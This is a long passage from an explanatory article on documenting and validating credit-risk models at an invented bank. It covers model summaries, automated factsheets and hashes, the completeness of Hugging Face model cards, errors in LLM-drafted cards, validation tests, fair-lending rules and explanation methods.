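| Limit: recession | US unemployment stayed below 5% throughout the data. If it reaches 5%, the owner reports to the committee within a week |
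| More detail | Development document, including results with estimated outcomes for refused applicants |
| Expiry | 12 months after approval, or earlier if the data, method or sales channel changes |

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the model's correct alarms against its false alarms. An AUC of 0.78 means that, given a random borrower who defaulted and a random borrower who repaid, the model gives the defaulter the higher risk 78% of the time.

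As Sendak and colleagues point out, AUC does not measure whether the estimates are the right size. If the loan model doubled every estimate, the order of the borrowers would stay the same and so would the AUC, but the bank would expect 8% of them to default instead of 4%. The summary therefore also compares predicted with actual defaults. The row on practical effect is for readers like the business analyst, who would otherwise have to guess whether a gain of 0.03 matters.

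The comparison with the scorecard is probably slightly biased toward the new model. The scorecard had already helped to turn away the applicants it ranked worst, so the test leaves out many of the cases that the scorecard got right.

The match between 4.0% and 4.1% also doesn't rule out a true default rate of 6%, because if the loans sold to debt collectors are missing from the data, they are missing from this test too. The entry on test data does at least show a validator that nobody has yet tested the model on later loans or on records from another source.

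### Limits that staff can act on

Developers could have written the limit on short credit histories as "The model may be less accurate for customers with limited credit history." That is true, but it mostly protects its author from blame. A loan officer can't use it, because it doesn't define "limited" or explain whether the estimates are too high or too low, or what to do about the error.

The version in the summary gives the officer a condition to check on the application, the direction and size of the error, and an instruction. To write it, the developers had to break down their results by length of borrower history. The model predicted 27 defaults among the 600 borrowers with short histories, and 42 defaulted. It predicted 373 among the other 9,400, and 368 defaulted. The overall figures look excellent because the 15 extra defaults are few among 10,000 loans, and the overestimate of 5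 for the other borrowers offsets a third of them.

Validators can also test a precise limit. They can ask why the developers chose 24 months and whether the problem extends to applicants with 30 months of history. If the bank later finds that a third of its applicants have short histories, the committee can decide whether a model that needs so much manual review is worth having.

Some limits can't be quantified. Nobody at the invented bank knows how wrong the model would be in a recession, because the data doesn't contain one. The developers can still state the range of economic conditions in the data and name the person who must act when the economy moves outside that range. But a summary with 20 such limits would be no better than the vague sentence, because officers would stop reading. The one-page summary should include only the limits that change what someone does, and the rest can go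 in the development document.

### Does anyone read them?

Model documentation may become paperwork that nobody reads. Developers tend to find it dull to write, and Piorkowski and colleagues cite research in which readers complained that software documentation was incomplete, hard to understand or out of date. Writing it also takes time. If the invented bank had 200 models and spent 35 hours on each summary, roughly what the healthcare group spent, the summaries would take 7,000 hours, or nearly four years of one person's work. Later summaries should take less time because teams can reuse the template.

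The American government has recently accepted a version of this objection in healthcare. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of federally certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply with it, such as a warning score for sepsis. The facts include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, training data, performance, known risks and maintenance. The rule also requires developers to manage the tool's risks. This summary comes from Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary-site article that opposes the rule's repeal.

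The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, proposed in December 2025 to "fully remove" these model-card requirements. ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, also listed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria for removal. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness.

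The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that ONC had scaled back the wider plan and cut only 14 criteria. But it still removed the model cards, effective December 28, 2026. The agency argued that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms should be handled by the Food and Drug Administration and under the federal rule against discrimination.

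Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but a small hospital may not have the bargaining power or know what to ask for. The department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

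I think ONC was right that a doctor on a night shift has no time to read 31 facts. A loan officer with a queue of applicants doesn't either, so both should get a much shorter label. But I think ONC was wrong to treat this as a reason to stop collecting the facts, because a purchasing committee or a validator may need them, if only once, before the first use, and can't easily reconstruct them afterwards.

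Limited evidence suggests that people choosing models pay attention to model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This doesn't show that people read the cards, because a good card may simply make a model look well maintained.

For banks, the objection is strongest against long documents for minor models. A few pages are enough for the invented bank's forecast of calls to its phone line. The validators may be the only people who ever read the loan model's whole development document, which is acceptable if it helps them find errors and everyone else can get what they need from the summary.

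Where the summary appears probably matters as much as what it says. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted information about a model to be available whenever they used it, preferably inside the software. At the invented bank, the loan screen could show the warning about short credit histories only when an applicant has one. The bank could test the warning by asking ten loan officers what they would do with an applicant who has 14 months of credit history. If most of them don't know, the bank should first try changing the screen.

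## Collecting the facts automatically and checking them

Suppose the invented bank's data scientists type every number in the loan model's summary by hand. A week later they refit the model, and its ranking accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.77. Unless someone updates the summary, it still describes the old model. Software that runs alongside the training code can copy the new figure into the record, with the time and the version of the data. But nobody can program it to work out why the bank wants the model or what staff should never use it for.

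| Fact | Best source | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Software, during the training run | The data may lack records it ought to contain |
| Code version and settings | Software, during the training run | A run on someone's laptop may leave no trace |
| Test results | Software, when the test ends | The developers may have chosen a poor test |
| Time of release, and who released the model | Software, from the login | Several people may share one account |
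| Purpose and forbidden uses | Owner | The wording may be too vague to apply |
| Limits and what to do about them | Developers and validators | They may miss a limit or play it down |
| Reasons for choices | Developers, on the day | They may have forgotten by the time they write |

Some facts need both software and human judgment. One example is the loan model's limitation with short credit histories. Software can count predicted and actual defaults, but a person had to choose which groups to compare and decide that the difference mattered. If the software tried hundreds of groups instead, some would look bad by chance.

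### From a training run to a stored factsheet

IBM sells software called AI Factsheets, which shares its name with the format IBM researchers proposed in 2018. IBM's *AI governance tutorial* follows a data scientist at a fictional lender, Golden Bank, who builds a model to decide on mortgage applications. This is a vendor's demonstration, so it is good evidence of what the software is designed to do, but not of how often it fails in a real bank. The steps are as follows.

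1. A person opens an entry in the inventory, types the model's name, description and purpose, and selects an owner.
2. The same person links the entry to the project where the data scientist will build the model, and to a separate space for testing it.
3. The data scientist runs a notebook, a document that mixes code with explanations. The code loads the training data, fits the model and saves it, while some extra code collects facts about the training, including its accuracy scores.
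4. The data scientist reviews the resulting factsheet, attaches the model to the inventory entry and picks a version number.
5. The data scientist copies the model into the testing space and switches it on there. The software then moves the entry from the development phase to the validation phase.
6. Someone answers a risk questionnaire. The software calculates a risk tier from the answers, and a person can override it.

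Most of the automation is in the third and fifth steps. In the sixth, the user copies the accuracy score from one screen and pastes it into another, and could easily paste an old figure by mistake. The score is also called "training accuracy", which suggests that it measures performance on the data used to fit the model. If so, it is a poor guide to performance on new applicants, even when the software records it correctly.

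The questionnaire also asks whether the training data has information on protected groups. The tutorial's answer is no, because the data is anonymized. But anonymized data can still have columns for age or sex, so someone would have to check the columns before answering.

Automatic collection can also fail to start. AI Factsheets collects facts only about models that someone has chosen to track, according to IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance*. A rival product from Databricks records settings and results automatically in ordinary notebooks, but developers who start a run with one particular command have to switch the recording on themselves. A bank can catch these gaps by having its release system reject any model that lacks a record of its training run.

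A factsheet may also lose its history. IBM warns that the software keeps only the most recent activity in each category, so an evaluation in live use overwrites the one from before release. Arnold and colleagues had proposed a permanent record instead. If the invented bank's committee approves the loan model in March and an auditor asks in November what evidence the committee had, the live factsheet may hold only the October results. The bank should export a copy on the day of approval and store it where nobody can edit it.

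Exported copies also protect the bank when a product changes, because the bank may need its records for longer than the vendor supports the software that produced them. IBM's *AI Factsheets* documentation, for example, states that IBM no longer supports the software as a standalone product and that customers must move to its larger governance product.

### Tying the record to the model in use

A version number that people choose, such as 1.0.2, usually links a record to a model. According to IBM's *Tracking model versions in use cases*, a user can pick a standard increase or type a custom number, and can edit it later. A record and a file both labeled "1.0" may therefore describe different models. Names are no more reliable, since IBM allows several models from outside its platform to share one name in the inventory.

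A file fingerprint, or hash, is much harder to get wrong. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character in the file gives a completely different one. PyPI, a public library of software packages, lists hashes for the files it distributes. One hash for an early release of IBM's package for collecting facts is 64 characters long and begins with 6921cd9f. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one listed.

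When the committee approves the loan model, the invented bank could store a hash of the model file, then recompute the hash from the live file every night. If the two hashes differ, the bank is running something the committee did not approve. A harmless refit and a serious error both produce a mismatch, so a person has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

A hash also covers only the file it was computed from. Suppose the loan model expects monthly income, and separate code divides each applicant's annual income by 12. If an engineer accidentally removes that line from the live system, the model receives incomes that are 12 times too high, yet the model file and its hash stay the same. The bank therefore also needs hashes for the preparation code, the settings and the training data. Prompt templates, which are saved instructions for a language model, have a similar problem. In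 IBM's *Tracking an AI asset programmatically*, a template keeps the same identifying hash after a developer connects it to a new installation of its language model.

Anyone who can edit both the model and its record can replace the hash too. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes research tools that digitally sign the record during training, so that later edits are detectable. A simpler defense is to keep the approved hashes in a system that developers can't write to.

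Once the record holds these details, software can run several comparisons to find out whether it is stale.

| Compare | With | A mismatch suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the live model | Hash in the approved record | Someone has replaced or refitted the model |
| Hash of the training table today | Hash from the training run | Someone has corrected, added or deleted loans since |
| Cutoff and settings in the lending system | Settings in the record | The bank's decisions have changed even if the model has not |
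| Version in the latest test results | Version in live use | Nobody has tested the version in use |
| Owner's name | Staff directory | The owner has left or changed jobs |

The date of a record's last edit is a weaker sign of whether it is up to date. Correcting a spelling mistake makes a two-year-old record look current, and a record that nobody has edited for a year may still be right.

### How complete are model cards in practice?

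Banks keep their model records private, so there seem to be no large public studies of them. The best evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish an AI model and a card describing it.

The first large study, *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the sections in each card. They found a section on training in 74.3% of the cards, but one on limitations in only 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of the cards had a section on limitations. A keyword search can miss limitations listed under an unusual heading, but probably not often enough to explain such a large gap.

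Environmental impact was the rarest section, appearing in only 639 cards. Model-building tools had apparently written 542 of these sections automatically, so people wrote at most 97. Automation helps with a fact that a machine can measure and few people report.

Later studies suggest that the imbalance has lasted. Of the 100 cards examined in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% gave the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 60% covered uses outside its scope, and about 20% explained how to interpret its results. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the sample is much smaller and the method differs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found some discussion of intended use, limits, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, and noted that a card's length does not show whether it includes such discussion.

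The study by Erfan and colleagues is the most useful for anyone designing an automatic record. They used software to build an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of facts about a model and its parts, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The software also scored each list for completeness. The required fields were 100% complete, but they include items such as a serial number and the file format version. The fields that correspond to a model card, such as limitations and datasets, were on average only 19.5% complete. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 of these descriptions had any real content.

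The cards may have contained some of the missing facts in a form the software could not extract. Either way, the overall average of 54 out of 100 is almost meaningless, because it combines fields such as serial numbers with fields such as safety limits. If a bank's dashboard shows that its records are 90% complete, the first thing to ask is which fields are missing.

### Cards written by language models

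A language model can read a project's files and draft the missing text in minutes. Three papers from 2026 tested this in different ways.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched 2,541 research papers with their code and Hugging Face pages. Language models wrote a reference card for each paper from all three sources, and human experts checked a sample. Ten other setups then wrote the cards from the paper alone. The researchers measured completeness and quality separately. Completeness was the share of the reference card's fields that a draft filled in, while three language models scored quality from 1 to 5 on a sample of 500.

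On model cards, the best-performing model scored 4.55 for quality but left out about 21% of the fields. GPT-5-Mini had the second-highest quality score, 4.28, but filled in only about 22% of the fields. A reader who judged its cards by the quality of the text could easily miss that most of the fields were missing. Across all ten models, completeness was lowest for subjects like ethics and maintenance, where the sources contained little information. Giving the best-performing model the other sources as well barely helped, so it had apparently overlooked available facts. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, since the same model had selected passages for the reference cards and a larger model from its family was one of the judges.

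In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) deleted the model cards of 48 popular and well-documented models and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the remaining files. They instructed it to give a source for every fact or write "Insufficient information". A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct. The other 22 each had one to three faulty sections out of more than 30.

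About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the text and the source it cited, such as a wrong dataset size. Another 23% were invented claims. For example, one card's claim that a model specialized in a language was based only on the model's name. The remaining 17% were citations that the jury could not verify. The files were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. For one speech-recognition model, a setting was 80 in the paper and 128 in the configuration file.

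The true error rate could be higher because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also on the jury, a section counted as wrong only if two jurors agreed, and no person checked the verdicts. The jury also read only the files that each card cited, so it could not detect an important fact the card had left out.

*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) went further to avoid blanks. The system queries a model's paper repeatedly until it finds no new information. It then fills any empty fields with entries based on the cards of similar models. It never fills in a developer's name or contact details this way, but it may fill in intended uses and limitations.

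The researchers built a benchmark of 1,200 cards annotated by people and had two groups of students rate a sample of 100. Both groups ranked the human-written cards first on all five measures, including accuracy and usefulness, and usually ranked the new system second. Two language-model judges rating the same kinds of cards often ranked the new system first, and on cards for datasets both did so on every measure. A bank that used one language model to write its records and another to grade them could therefore get much higher grades than its own validators would give.

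Filling in a model's record with details from similar models is especially risky in a bank. The invented bank's personal-loan model underestimates defaults among customers with short credit histories. Suppose its credit-card model overestimates them. If a system copied the credit-card model's limitation into the personal-loan record, the warning would be clear and plausible but the opposite of the truth. A loan officer who believed it might approve applicants who need a second look.

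### What carries over to a bank

The completeness percentages from Hugging Face don't carry over to banks. Many people who publish there are volunteers with no validator or supervisor to satisfy, and most of the models generate text or images rather than estimate credit losses. A bank can refuse to release a model until its owner has filled in every field. But compulsory fields may encourage people to type anything that gets them past the form, and a filled field can contain little real information, as the 211 real descriptions among nearly 98,000 models show.

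The same kinds of error probably do occur in banks. A bank also has code, notes and slides that contradict one another, and a language model asked to summarize them may report one figure without mentioning that another contradicts it. Banks may even be at a disadvantage, because few of their models have a published research paper. When Toma and colleagues withheld the papers for the 26 projects that had them, the section on uses outside the model's scope was empty for 19, while the section on intended uses was never empty. It seems fairly easy to infer a model's purpose from its files, but much harder to infer what it should not be used for.

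These tests used language models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models will probably miss less and copy figures more accurately, but they still can't recover a decision that nobody wrote down.

Suppose the invented bank has 200 model summaries with 20 fields each, and staff have left 800 of the 4,000 fields blank. A language model fills in 600 of them, which raises completeness from 80% to 95%, but gets 60 wrong. The bank has gained 540 correct entries and replaced 60 visible gaps with errors that look like the correct entries around them. This is a good result if the errors concern file formats, but if they concern limits, the bank would have been better off with the blanks, because a validator is more likely to ask about a blank.

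A language model should draft the factual fields, such as data sources and changes between versions, and people should write the purpose, forbidden uses and limits. The language model could help them by drafting questions, such as "The files contain no results for borrowers with under 24 months of history. Did anyone test the model on this group?" A specific question like this is more useful than a paragraph of general caution.

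### A source for every field

In the experiment by Toma and colleagues, every fact was supposed to have a source, but the most common error was a source that did not support the text. Someone therefore has to open each source and compare it with the text.

At the invented bank, each field could hold the entry, the file it came from, that file's hash and the exact place in the file. For a judgment, the source is a named person and a date. The source must be about the model being documented, so limits can't be borrowed from another model. Software can then compare numbers and dates. If two sources disagree, the draft shows both and a developer resolves the conflict. An entry without a source is reset to "unknown". A person reads the sources for every limit and forbidden use, and for a sample of the other fields.

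Applied to a machine-written draft of the loan model's record, the check might produce these results.

| Draft entry | Source given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy is 0.78 | Test output for version 1.0 | Figures match |
| The developers cap incomes at $250,000 | Preparation code | Wrong: the code has $300,000 |
| Default means 90 days behind | Development document | Conflict: the code that labels defaults uses 60 days |
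| Branch managers also use the model | None | Back to "unknown"; ask the owner |
| Estimates are too low for short credit histories | Test output by length of history | Supported: 4.5% predicted, 7.0% actual |
| Nobody knows how the model would do in a recession | Lead data scientist, with date | A judgment that validators can question |
| The data includes every personal loan from 2023 and 2024 | Description of the training table | Text matches |

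The check takes time, but much less than writing the record from scratch, and most of that time is spent on the entries that could do harm. Finding the conflict over the definition of default would by itself justify the effort.

The last entry is false, but it passes because the record agrees with its source, the table's hash matches, and every field is filled in. Whoever wrote the description didn't know that loans the bank had sold to debt collectors were missing. Only a comparison with the loan ledger would reveal the gap.

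## Independent validation

A validator at the invented bank starts with a folder from the developers containing the development document, the one-page summary, the training data, the code, the test results and the model file itself. Some weeks later, the validation team sends the model risk committee a report with its findings and a recommendation. OSFI lets a firm use its own staff or objective outsiders for this work, as long as the review is independent of development.

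The Federal Reserve divides validation into three parts. Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's estimates with what happened. The third part is monitoring, but because the loan model is not in use yet, validators can only judge whether the monitoring plan would work.

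### Rerunning the developers' results

The team recomputes the model file's hash to make sure it has version 1.0, then reruns the training code. With the same data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the software's random choices), it should get the same model and the same AUC of 0.78 on the 10,000 held-back loans. If it gets 0.75, the developers probably did something they didn't write down, such as deleting some loans by hand.

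If validators rerun a model from its record and get the original results, the record is complete enough to reproduce the model. But the rerun also repeats any errors in the data, such as missing loans that the bank had sold to debt collectors.

The validators therefore need tests of their own. In its October 2025 slides, the PRA warned that firms often test models on clean data and then use them on messier data, which makes the test results too optimistic. They could take 1,000 real applications, blank out some incomes, add a zero to others, and see how the estimates change. They could also lower one applicant's income step by step. The estimated risk should rise or stay level, and if it falls, the developers need to explain why.

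### A simpler model for comparison

A validator can check some models against theory, for example by deriving the price of a bond independently. But no theory predicts the form of several hundred decision trees fitted to past loans. The Federal Reserve accepts that comparison with other models may be more practical in such cases.

The team builds a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It then tests this model, the old scorecard and the trees on 20,000 loans the bank made between January and October 2025. These loans are more recent than any in the developers' data, and their 12-month outcomes are now complete.

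| Model | AUC | Defaults remaining without the 4,000 riskiest loans |
|---|---|---|
| Old scorecard | 0.74 | 475 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 440 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.77 | 430 |

The trees would have avoided 45 more defaults than the scorecard, but the regression would have avoided 35 of those. The bank therefore gains only 10 avoided defaults among 16,000 loans from the trees' extra complexity, and a difference that small could be luck. The PRA suggests that simpler techniques may be more suitable where machine learning improves performance only a little. The head of consumer lending may still prefer the trees, but should have to give a reason.

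A simple model can also show whether a complex one relies on something unexpected. Jung and Bracke (2019) compared a machine-learning model of mortgage defaults with a simpler model and found that the two had very similar main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the importance of the interest rate. This is reassuring about the complex model, but it also weakens the case for using it.

### More defaults than the model predicted

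The model predicted that 800 (4.0%) of the 20,000 later loans would default, but 1,000 (5.0%) did. The validators first make sure that both figures count a default at 90 days, because the developers' code and document had used different cutoffs.

Some gap is normal even for a perfect model, because borrowers default or repay partly by luck. The standard error measures how large such gaps typically are. If each loan has a 4% chance of default and the loans are independent, it is

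√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points.

The observed gap is 1.0 percentage point, about seven standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap that large far less than once in a billion tests.

The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, but a recession or a rise in interest rates hits many of them at once. If such shared causes typically move the bank's default rate by half a percentage point from year to year, the combined standard error is about 0.52 points, and the gap falls from seven standard errors to about two. The gap is therefore too large to be bad luck with individual borrowers, but a bad year for borrowers generally could still explain it.

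Breaking the results down by predicted risk helps to show what kind of error the model makes.

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 8,000 | 80 | 100 |
| 2% to 5% | 7,000 | 230 | 280 |
| Over 5% | 5,000 | 490 | 620 |

The model still ranks borrowers well, since those in each higher band default much more often than those in the band below. But its estimates are too low by roughly the same proportion in every band. The bank lends to anyone with an estimate below 8%. An applicant whom the model puts at 7% has a true risk of nearly 9%, so the bank would approve a loan it meant to refuse.

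The developers could multiply every estimate by 1.25 to fix the average, but the validators should find the cause first. They drew the later loans from the loan ledger, and when they look up the 1,000 defaults, they find that the bank had sold 200 of them to debt collectors. Without those, 800 of 19,800 loans defaulted, or 4.04%, almost exactly what the model predicted. The developers' data had left out defaulted loans that the bank sold.

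Putting the missing loans back may not be enough. The complete records for 2023 and 2024 have a default rate of 6%, so a model refitted to them might predict too many defaults in 2025. The developers have to refit the model and test it again, preferably on loans made after October 2025. If they keep adjusting it until it does well on the same 20,000 loans, those loans no longer provide an independent test.

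### Approval rates for two groups

Validators can learn little from the later loans about how the model treats applicants, because those loans include only people the bank approved. So they run the model on recent applications, including refused ones. If the model would approve 60% of applicants in one ethnic group and 45% in another, the ratio of the approval rates is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75.

The four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring tests, is a common yardstick. The guidelines generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the threshold is 48%, and the second group's rate is below it.

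The rule is only a prompt to investigate. It ignores sample size. With 20 applicants in each group, the model would approve 12 and 9, a gap of about one standard error that could easily be chance. With 2,000 in each group, the same percentages are about 10 standard errors apart. The ratio also doesn't show what caused the gap. The second group may have more recent missed payments, or the model may overestimate its risk.

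Passing the test doesn't prove much either. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.84, which passes, although the bank refuses the second group four times as often.

Validators can compare predicted with actual defaults within each group. If the model predicts that 8% of approved borrowers in one group will default and only 6% do, the lender is probably also refusing people in that group who would have repaid. The team can then remove one input at a time, refit the model, and see whether the gap narrows without much loss of accuracy.

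### Regulation B after July 2026

The federal law behind such tests changed in 2026. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had endorsed an "effects test" that made disparate impact illegal unless the lender had a sufficient business justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, has removed that language. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the act does not provide for an effects test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

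The CFPB reasoned that the act's text does not mention effects, and that the regulation had relied only on congressional committee reports. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this act. Neutral criteria remain illegal if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favor or disfavor people.

The change does not affect disparate-impact liability under the Fair Housing Act or state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*). It also may not last, because it is being challenged in court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), the second suit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

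A ratio of 0.75 is therefore no longer evidence of a federal violation by itself, at least for a personal loan and on the CFPB's reading of the act. The bank still has good reasons to calculate the ratio, because it may lend in states with their own rules, and a court could restore the federal test while this year's loans are still outstanding. The new emphasis on intention also makes the development document more important, because it may be the best evidence of why the developers included each input. Regulation B still lets lenders collect some otherwise forbidden information, such as race, to test themselves.

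The revised commentary on Regulation B also calls for validation when a scoring system uses an applicant's age. A statistically sound system may use age as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. To keep that status, the lender must revalidate the system periodically on its own data. The CFPB suggests checking the delinquency rate in each score band, much as the validators did with the later loans. If the loan model uses age, the bank is therefore required to validate it.

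### Explaining which inputs matter

Validators also want to know which inputs the several hundred trees rely on. Four common feature-attribution methods are meant to show this by attributing a share of the model's estimates to each input.

- SHAP divides one estimate among the inputs, by averaging how much each input changes the estimate when software adds it to every possible combination of the others.
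- LIME makes small changes to one application, records how the estimates move, and fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for similar applications.
- Partial dependence shows how the average estimate changes as one input varies, for example as income rises from $20,000 to $100,000.
- Permutation importance shuffles one input among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

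SHAP is easiest to follow with two inputs, such as an applicant's debts and missed payments. Suppose the average estimate is 4% and this applicant's is 10%. The estimate would be 9% using only the debts and 7% using only the missed payments. Debts add 5 points if they come first (from 4% to 9%) and 3 if they come second (from 7% to 10%), so their share is the average, 4 points. Missed payments add 3 points if they come first and 1 if they come second, so their share is 2 points. The two shares add up to the 6-point difference.

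To estimate the risk "using only the debts", the software typically fills in the other inputs from other applicants. This works well if the inputs are unrelated, but some, such as a loan's size and its monthly repayment, rise and fall together. The software may combine a $40,000 loan with a $50 monthly repayment, which no real applicant would have, and the model's output for such a case means little. SHAP may also give a high score to only one of two inputs that carry much the same information (Salih, 2024).

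In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) tested how much this matters. Both work in the Bank of England's model review division, and they published the research on the Bank's staff blog. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so they knew the inputs' true order of importance. The inputs were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a typical correlation of about 0.20. They fitted four kinds of model, applied all four methods, and repeated the exercise 500 times.

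When the inputs were independent, the methods recovered their true order of importance almost perfectly. When the inputs were correlated, typical agreement with the true order fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and in some runs it was negative. An example in the PRA's slides shows the rankings from all 16 combinations of model and method. Only five combinations ranked the most important input first, and three ranked second an input whose true rank was 35th or 36th.

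The explanation methods may not have caused all of these errors. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the formula that generated the data, but an explanation is supposed to describe the fitted model. If two inputs are correlated, a model can predict well while relying on the one that matters less in the formula, and an accurate explanation would show that reliance. The results are therefore stronger evidence against treating highly ranked inputs as causes of default than against using the rankings to describe a model.

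Supervisors differ on how far to trust interpretability measures. The Federal Reserve lists them among the ways to assess conceptual soundness, whereas the PRA told chief risk officers that such techniques are "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest examining how a model's output responds to structured "what if" changes. The validators could take 100 real applications and change only the number of recent missed payments, from none to two. If the estimates barely rise, the validators have found the flaw that comes from the loan officers' 500 exceptions, without having to rank any inputs.

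### Reasons for a refusal

An unreliable ranking of a model's inputs can also reach customers, because American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision or how to get those reasons. A loan model uses many inputs, so the bank needs a way to identify the few that mattered most.

CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on this subject as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The first, from 2022, told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). The second, from 2023, covered the proper use of sample forms.

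The duty remains, because it comes from the act and from a section of Regulation B that the 2026 rule did not amend. The official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness seems odd to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how a factor hurt the application, and giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

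The CFPB also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed. Suppose an applicant on the old scorecard gets 20 points for length of credit history and 30 for income, while people who narrowly passed average 45 and 40. The shortfalls are 25 and 10, so credit history comes first.

The trees don't produce points for each factor, so a bank may use SHAP shares instead. The comment allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but it doesn't mention SHAP. If the shares are wrong, the bank may send an inaccurate notice, such as one that blames the applicant's income when the problem was their debts. The applicant could then spend a year trying to fix the wrong thing. Cickovic and Serafino's experiment is only indirect evidence of this risk, because they compared rankings of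 inputs with the true order and didn't test the reasons for individual refusals.

One proposal is to group related inputs and explain the groups, which would make the explanations more stable. But a group called "credit behavior" may be too vague for a notice that must give specific reasons. The bank could calculate how much each group contributed to the decision, then name the facts within the group that counted against the applicant.

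To test the stated reasons for refusals, validators can take 200 refused applications, replace the input cited as the main reason in each with a value typical of approved applicants, and rerun the model. If that input is closely tied to another, as loan size is to monthly repayment, they change both. If the estimated risk hardly falls, this suggests that the stated reason is wrong.

Validators should also check cases that a loan officer decides. The bank sends applicants with short credit histories for manual review. If the model neither approves nor refuses such an application and the officer then turns it down, the reasons in the notice must come from both the model and the officer's assessment. A notice that the software writes before the officer has seen the file can't meet that requirement.

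### The monitoring plan and the report

The developers plan to compare predicted with actual defaults every month and raise an alarm if the gap exceeds three standard errors. The bank makes about 2,000 personal loans a month, so the monthly standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, and a gap of one point would usually be too small to set off the alarm. If the plan combined six months of loans, the standard error would fall to 0.18 points and the same gap would be well above the alarm threshold.

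The team then writes its report. It grades each finding by the harm the problem could do, however easy it is to fix.

| Finding | Severity | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The data omits loans sold to collectors, and the estimates are too low | High | Restore the loans, refit the model, and test it on newer loans |
| For 30 of 200 refused applications, changing the main stated reason hardly moves the estimate | High | Change how the software selects reasons |
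| The approval ratio between two groups is 0.75, and nobody has looked for an alternative | Medium | Test versions without each input |
| The trees do little better than a logistic regression | Medium | Justify the extra complexity |
| The monitoring plan would usually miss a one-point gap | Medium | Combine six months of loans |
| The development document gives no reason for the cap on incomes | Low | Add the reason |

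At this bank, a "high" finding is a problem that could lead to many wrong decisions or break the law, and the developers should fix it before the model goes live. Medium findings get a deadline, and low ones can wait for the next version. The bank should write these definitions before validation begins. Otherwise the head of consumer lending may argue, a week before launch, that a high finding should be medium.

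OSFI expects the report to include an overall recommendation on approval. Here it might be "Do not approve version 1.0. Resubmit once both high findings are closed." The committee decides what to do with the findings and isn't bound by the recommendation.

### AI agents in validation

Language models can read a developer's documents, run tests and draft findings, so banks have reason to try agents in validation. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026) argues in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* that comparing agent-assisted work with the old manual process gives agents too much credit. Before an agent can help, the bank has to digitize its evidence, match up versions and write automatic tests, and these improvements find faults without any language model.

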